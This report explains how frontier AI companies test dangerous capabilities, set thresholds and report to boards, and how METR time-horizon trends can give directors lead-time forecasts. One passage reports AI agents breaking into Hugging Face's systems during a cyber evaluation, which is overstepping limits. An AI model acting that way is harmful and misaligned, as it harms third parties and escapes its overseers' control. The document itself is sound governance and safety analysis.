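# Dangerous-capability evaluation trends as early warnings for the boards of frontier AI companies

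## What are capability evaluations, thresholds and risk indicators?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or a necessary part of such a task. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a new model, and some also run them during training. Most of the tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. Many companies have published policies that name levels of ability at which they will add safeguards, and test results are a large part of their evidence on whether a model has reached one of these levels.

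Boards of directors are involved because the possible responses to a dangerous capability are expensive, such as holding back a release, paying for much tighter security, or even stopping a training run. Directors have few options left if they first hear of the capability on the day a model shows it. Because companies test each new generation of models, the trend in results might give directors earlier warning than any single result.

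*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. Whether a skill qualifies depends on who is using the model. A novice who wants to make a pathogen lacks knowledge, materials and a laboratory, and a model supplies only some of these, whereas a state laboratory may lack almost nothing except what the model supplies.

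### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies

The simplest tests are question sets. Testers might give a model a description and images of a failed virology experiment, ask it to explain what went wrong, and compare its answers with those of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists virology troubleshooting as one of the biology tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), its survey of how its members test models.

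In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps on its own. The usual example in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. For automated AI research, the evaluation group METR built RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and scores models on it against human experts' solutions.

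In a human uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model, leave a control group with ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how well each does. CSIS cites two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did real laboratory work, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. The participants probably lacked more than written instructions. But models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, so the null result is weak evidence about today's models.

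The time and effort a test requires determine how often a company can repeat it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company can compare models on automated benchmarks (standardised tests) within days, while closer testing of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Uplift studies are so demanding that the Forum suggests running them periodically, independently of particular releases. The results that arrive often enough to plot as a trend therefore come mostly from the tests that provide the least direct evidence about actual harm.

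Test scores can also mislead at both ends of the scale. A low score may reflect poor elicitation. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability, using prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training. At the high end, a test becomes saturated when models pass nearly all of its tasks, so it can no longer measure improvement.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

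A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or take other set steps. Companies mostly write their thresholds as sentences:

- In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company counts a model as Critical if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from nothing more than a high-level goal.
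- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.
- One of the levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google research team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

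OpenAI also has a lower level, High. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires it to have safeguards.

The OpenAI announcement also shows how a threshold works in practice. On August 7, 2026, the company reported that it could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement. It tightened the isolation of its test environments and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. A few months' notice might have spared the company this interruption. Developers commonly act on a threshold because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed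 it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without having shown that a model had crossed a threshold.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An AI threshold might limit the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

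Such a probability depends on the model's ability, how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. The risk from a model can therefore rise or fall while its ability stays the same.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They propose that a company first set a limit on risk, then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. The company uses the risk model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit. That finding helps to set the capability threshold, which then becomes the main basis for the company's decisions. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a firm limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. In practice, companies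 have mostly not set such limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that their frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas risk management in aviation and nuclear power uses them.

A more immediate difficulty in plotting a trend is that test scores can't be compared directly with a threshold written in words. In that report's comparison, xAI and Magic tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. For the other developers, someone has to decide which score represents the threshold, and the date when the trend crosses it depends on that choice.

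### Risk indicators and control indicators

In other industries, a key risk indicator is a measurable signal that stands in for a risk and that managers report regularly to those who oversee it. The idea is older than AI companies' current policies. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*, a general guide written with board oversight in mind, dates from about fifteen years ago. Three academics at North Carolina State University wrote it for COSO, a US body that issues guidance on corporate risk and controls.

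Much of the value of such an indicator depends on its timing. A lagging indicator records trouble that has already happened, while a leading indicator changes before it happens. O'Reilly's *Key Risk Indicators* gives an example from customer credit, in which the bills a company has had to write off are a lagging indicator and the reported results of its 25 largest customers are a leading one, since a customer's finances usually weaken before it stops paying.

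*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies key risk indicators to AI and pairs them with key control indicators, which measure how well safeguards work, for example how often testers succeed in talking a model out of its refusals. If the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y. In an example labeled as fictional, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a cyber benchmark, the company must maintain level 3 on a published scale of security against theft of the model, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Setting any two of the score, the safeguard and the tolerated risk determines the third. If the company cannot reach the required safeguard, development stops until it can.

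The scheme's weak point is the link between the 60% figure and the damage. Campos and colleagues would establish it by surveying experts. They might ask, for instance, which task a model must be able to do to raise a cybercrime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. They concede that such links remain hard to establish. A board that adopted the scheme today would benefit from deciding in advance, but its threshold would rest on expert judgement.

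A model's score on a cyber test is an early sign compared with a tally of AI-assisted break-ins, but it can still come too late for a company to build defences. Once a finished model passes 60%, level 3 security is already due, and Campos and colleagues point out that strong containment takes a long time to put in place. Some companies run light tests during training to catch jumps sooner. A trend might give an even earlier warning by providing a lead time, which is the estimated time until a model crosses a capability threshold. Directors could then compare the lead time with the preparation time, which is how long the company needs to put the required safeguards in place.

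### Two premises

Using tests as warnings depends on two premises. The first is that a model that fails a test cannot do the harm in question. The second is that weaker precursor abilities appear before dangerous ones, giving testers advance notice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out and criticize both premises in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

Google relies on both. Under its framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities that a severe-harm scenario requires. Google also sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes the safety buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level look too thin, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds, so the framework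 already takes the rate of progress into account.

A model's failure on a test doesn't show that it is safe, because the testers may not have found the right way to get it to perform. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a cyber benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only lower bounds on ability. The example by itself supports only the weaker claim that the original testers stopped far too early. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that testers who outdo every plausible attacker could in principle judge the risk of misuse.

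Companies have not always met that standard. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a large error was low. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

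Precursors can also fail to provide a warning. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor so closely that both appear between two rounds of testing. One improvement in training may also produce both at once, leaving no warning period however often the model is tested. A breakthrough may even bypass the expected order. Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem under its first policy, which called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. The company reported in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict abilities across that range and that it had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It considered the danger minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

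### One result and a series of results

A single pass or fail result shows directors which side of a threshold a model is on, but not how fast the company is approaching that threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected later models to continue on that path and was planning as though each new one could reach its High threshold. A record of which thresholds had been crossed would not have shown directors this increase.

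The same two numbers are also easy to misread. A straight line through them rises about 16 points a month and reaches 100% in another month and a half, at which point the test saturates and the line is useless. The scores come from two different models, so readers need to know whether the testers put equal effort into eliciting both models' capabilities. No particular percentage corresponds to High. A director could therefore infer a crossing date that the data do not support or, once the scores flatten near the top, mistake the test's ceiling for a slowdown in progress. More results would help, and so would measures without a built-in ceiling, such as the time horizon (the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete with a stated probability). Directors would still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to justify spending money and delaying products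 on the basis of a lead time, before any model has crossed the threshold.

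## What are directors told now, and what do the rules require?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety policy requires anyone to tell directors when a model is likely to cross the next threshold. Under both policies, the board or one of its committees receives evaluation results, but only for models that already exist. Other companies promise less in their public policies.

### Anthropic

Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Once they have decided, they send the report, their decision and colleagues' feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The trust also gets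 regular briefings on training and evaluations. The company needs both bodies' approval only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

Each report covers test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. Its forward-looking part describes how Anthropic will keep monitoring and reducing the risks. The board also receives a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for better safeguards. Directors therefore get a plan for safeguards but no estimate of when the company will need them. The threshold for automated AI research comes closest to providing one, because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

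Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required more. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect test performance. The current version does not require these estimates. The 2024 revision also lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of better methods. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too quickly. These reasons were sensible, but the changes made trends harder to identify, because there would be fewer results and the tests would keep changing.

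### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires reporting before model releases rather than on fixed dates. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. For each test, staff have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study. Executives accept or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

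That committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the 2025 Paris summit on AI. It has apparently used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had delayed model releases. Another member, Paul Christiano, has evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. So at least one board committee could probably make good use of a technical forecast.

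The framework relies on forecasts. OpenAI is to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and a model that it forecasts will become Critical needs extra protection during development. But the main text doesn't specify who makes these forecasts, how they make them, or whether directors see them. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI explicitly gave a Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks and reporting regularly, with recommendations to help the company plan ahead. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it still exists.

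### The SaferAI study

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of company policies. It scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria were derived from Campos and colleagues' proposal for paired risk and control indicators. Both the study and the proposal came from SaferAI.

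Stelling and colleagues found little about reporting lines at the other large developers. Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to its framework, but doesn't make clear what power they have. Meta mentions a leadership team. xAI scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Amazon's testers must tell senior leaders about any result that exceeds a critical threshold, so the policy doesn't require them to report a model that is only approaching one. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, commits to sharing detailed results with its governance board and executives at least every six months, though SaferAI helped to write that framework.

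| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 companies | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The middle column includes risk indicators. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating thresholds in numbers, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the few that are numerical. A model meets it if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. No company gave a figure for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum success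 rate for attempts to get around them.

Governance had the widest gap between the typical company and the best available practice. Only OpenAI and South Korea's Naver scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. No company had a central risk function that coordinates all its work on AI risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

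Evaluation schedules were also mostly missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a common element of these policies, yet seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. Estimating a lead time requires a numerical threshold for the trend to cross and results at known intervals, and most of the policies provide neither.

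The scores measure written promises, so a company with good private practice but a thin public document does badly. Low scores also partly reflect how far a company's policy differs from a scheme that SaferAI itself designed. The study assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

No company appears to have published what its directors see. Anthropic comes closest, since it publishes a redacted version of the Risk Report that its board receives. OpenAI publishes test results with its major releases, but not the Capabilities Reports or the papers that go to the board committee. Some directors may already get charts of progress over time, but only if an executive chose to provide them.

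### Legal and voluntary duties

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the clearest duty to forecast. The Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so it is very nearly a lead time with an uncertainty range. It can draw on forecasts made with other developers, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

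The same chapter requires a company to assign oversight of these risks to its board in a supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body. It does not expressly require the company to show that body the estimate. The public may not see the estimate either, because the company sends the full framework to the EU's AI Office and is allowed to publish just a summary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is such a summary. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under the Code and sets out three risk tiers for cyberattacks. It does not estimate when a model will reach the next tier. The full version may do so, so the omission is not evidence of a breach, but it prevents outsiders from checking the forecast against events. An estimate published in May could have been tested within a few months, when OpenAI concluded that Astra had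 met its Critical threshold, which has almost the same wording as the top cyber tier.

The document contains two weaker forms of advance notice. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for doing so. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

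California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their capability thresholds, their internal governance and the risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not require them to forecast. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The law does not require companies to give these summaries to directors. It does require them to inform directors, at least once a quarter, about the safety concerns that employees have raised through an anonymous internal channel and how the company responded.

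*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the California law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims, and reports that it has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fines give a company some reason to follow any forecasting process it writes into its framework, but also a reason to leave such a process out.

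The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover what executives must report to directors, but the announced deadlines do not mention forecasts. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a pilot in which METR and three other outside groups examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

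### Is a verdict on each model enough?

There is a decent case for telling directors only which thresholds each model has crossed. A verdict on a threshold can reflect everything the company knows, including expert judgement that a trend line leaves out. Developers already build in some caution by acting when they cannot rule out a crossing. A company can also hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. On this view, a forecast mainly adds false precision, and a similar worry led Anthropic to give up its numerical buffer.

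Astra's history gives this argument some support. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that the model might be Critical, and released it with a *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, less than four weeks later. The company could do this quickly partly because it had already been strengthening its cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had done so with each launch since February, when it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was already planning for High models in December 2025, about two months before that deployment.

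The interruption in August still delayed training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28. The lack of a forecast does not explain all of this delay. The two-week pause followed a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, and earlier notice of its abilities might not have prevented the pause.

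But the incident does weaken the argument that a company can simply hold a model back. The agents did their damage during a test, so delaying a release would not have stopped them. OpenAI recognised this kind of danger in 2025 by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development. It had not yet specified those safeguards, and the rule was to halt development until it had. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 18, with Astra already in testing, OpenAI was still saying it would revise the framework.

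Safeguards can also take much longer than four weeks to build. In October 2024 Anthropic described stronger protections against misuse and theft that its teams were already developing. It switched them on in May 2025, at least seven months after the work began. The protections may have been ready before the company needed them, but it would have been unwise to wait until a finished model had been evaluated before starting work on them.

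Pausing has also become a less certain fallback. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Its current policy commits it to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic can still choose to pause at other times. If a company might carry on before its safeguards are finished, its directors have more reason to want work on them to start early.

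Advance notice therefore matters most for abilities that are dangerous inside the company, during training and testing. If the danger comes mainly from outside users, a verdict gives much of the same protection, provided that the board is willing to delay a product despite the commercial cost. Directors don't need an exact date, even for abilities that are dangerous inside the company. A range of dates that included August would have given OpenAI's board committee grounds to ask in the spring whether anyone had specified the Critical safeguards.

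## How do separate test results become a trend and a lead time?

The best-developed method for estimating such a range of dates starts with METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Testers can keep adding longer tasks, so they can plot models released years apart on the same axis.

### From tasks to a time horizon

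Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software marks every answer.

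METR then timed people doing the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts, most of them by hired professionals. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without usable timings, researchers estimated the length. The people were skilled but new to each task, so an hour on this scale means an hour's work for a capable newcomer. On a few real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

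The model makes about eight separate attempts at each task (six in METR's later tests), since it may pass once and fail the next time. Models tend to pass most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, and a logistic curve summarises the decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to a model's passes and failures gives h and β for that model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%. With natural logarithms, it equals h × e^(−1.39/β).

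An invented model with h = 16 hours and β = 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. On the curve, its chance of success is 92% on a one-hour task, 36% on a 32-hour task and 14% on a 128-hour task. Because the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, a model can do some tasks of a worrying length well before its horizon reaches that length.

METR corrects two common misreadings of time horizons on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon typically completes tasks several times faster than a person would, so the two hours are not how long it works. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, so it does not have an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and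 had mixed results on the rest.

Using a 50% success rate greatly affects the length of the time horizon but barely affects its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if a model can do a task half the time today, a later model will do it 80% of the time after about two more doublings. The right percentage depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry easily may need only an occasional success, whereas a company that hands its research to unsupervised models needs them to be reliable. The method cannot yet measure very high reliability, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

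### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, including only models that were at the frontier when they were released. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line by ordinary least squares. The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon takes to double.

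The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. The line fitted to all the frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the range by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The range therefore covers chance variation in which tasks were in the suite and how the attempts turned out, but not a future change in the trend.

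Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so METR found the exponential growth in the data and did not build it into the method. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, since a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports them. Allowing for errors in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

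The slope has still changed a good deal since March 2025:

| Published | Tasks | Period the line covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | new suite with longer tasks | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months |

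The January rows all come from one revision, in which METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected 53. The rows differ mostly because they start in different years and progress sped up. But the new tasks also made the trend steeper. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one, using largely the same models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and lowering early points while raising later ones steepens the line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

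The revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nonetheless described the suite as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Any set of tasks has a ceiling, because once a model fails few of them, the results can't be used to locate the task length at which it would fail half. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

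### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the ageing suite on November 20 with one that has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reports results for public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

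That rate falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the longer tasks have not revealed a slowdown that the old suite was too short to detect. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. True growth is slower than the line shows if the estimators overstate the length of long tasks more than short ones, and faster if they understate it more.

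METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

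### From a doubling time to a lead time

If a model's current level doubles every D months, then after L months it will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). Setting the result equal to the threshold and solving for L gives:

lead time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold is reached. A threshold eight times the current level is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

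In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for a model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central date was mid-2029. Going from a 40-hour week to 167 hours takes about two doublings, or seven to eight months at the current rate, so the November figures point to mid-2027 instead. The 2025 arithmetic was sound, but it assumed too slow a growth rate. Kwa and colleagues also tried the steeper trend of 2024 and 2025, which gave a date around 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it depended on only seven models. Their main 80% range, about two years wide, left out changes in the trend, which they said were a major part of their uncertainty.

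This example uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate its own lead time. The latest model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8 to 32 hours reflecting the limited number of tasks and attempts. The doubling time is 4 months, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 6 months because the trend line is fitted to a limited number of models. The company has set its threshold at a horizon of 128 hours, which is three doublings away. The central estimate of the lead time is therefore 3 × 4 = 12 months.

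Either error can move the date. If the true horizon is already 32 hours, only two doublings remain, and if it is 8 hours, four remain. The table gives the lead time in months for each combination:

| True current horizon | Doubling in 2.7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 5.4 | 8 | 12 |
| 16 hours | 8.1 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 hours | 10.8 | 16 | 24 |

The corners of the table, 5.4 and 24 months, are too wide for a 95% range, because each needs both estimates to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

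1. A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard deviations each way. The error in the horizon is one doubling each way, so its standard deviation is 0.51 doublings, or 17% of the three that remain.
2. The error in the doubling time is a factor of 1.5 each way, which gives a standard deviation of about 21%.
3. The lead time is the product of the two, so the percentages combine as the square root of the sum of their squares: √(17² + 21²) ≈ 27%.
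4. On a logarithmic scale, 1.96 standard deviations of 27% correspond to a factor of about 1.7. Dividing and multiplying 12 months by 1.7 gives a 95% range of about 7 to 20 months.

The same method gives a 10% chance that the crossing comes within about 8.5 months. Because the errors multiply together, the range extends further after the central estimate (eight months) than before it (five months).

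The assumption that errors in the current horizon and the slope of the line are independent can fail. If the company estimates both from one short series and its latest model had a lucky test, the horizon will look too high and the line too steep. Both errors make the crossing seem closer than it is, while an unlucky test makes it seem further away. Linked errors like these widen the range towards the corners of the table.

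The lead time runs from the date of the latest point on the chart, so if directors see the chart two months after that date, a central estimate of twelve months leaves them ten. METR dates models by their public release, but a company has its models before then. For abilities that are dangerous during training and testing, the company should therefore date each point from when the model first worked in-house.

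The lead time also depends on how reliably the model must succeed. If the company applies its 128-hour threshold at 80% success, the same model's current level drops by a factor of four to six and the central lead time grows by 8 to 10 months.

### What the calculation assumes

Extending a straight line assumes that growth stays constant. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for some acceleration. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, an increase that should have taken almost nine months at the old rate. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, well above Cotra's first guess and well below the second, though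 it comes from a different suite.

The growth rate may be shifting again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a company in that position used the doubling time from the earlier period, its estimated lead time would be about twice as long as it should be.

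Gradual acceleration causes less error in a lead time when the threshold is close. If each doubling in the example series took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the three doublings would take just under 11 months instead of 12, and seven would take 21 months instead of 28. It is therefore safer to show a board a one-year lead time than a three-year one, even when both come from the same trend line.

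The tests also have to be comparable over time. When METR changed its tasks in January, it ran older models on the new suite and refitted the whole trend line. METR could retest only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A company can keep its own old models, so it should be able to retest more of them. It also has to put similar effort into elicitation each time, or the trend will partly reflect improvements in its testing.

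The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from about 2 minutes to about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that fitted its trend line while its models were in the 2-to-30-minute range would get a doubling time that was too short for longer horizons. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line, which is some reassurance for today's models, though this finding rests on few very long tasks.

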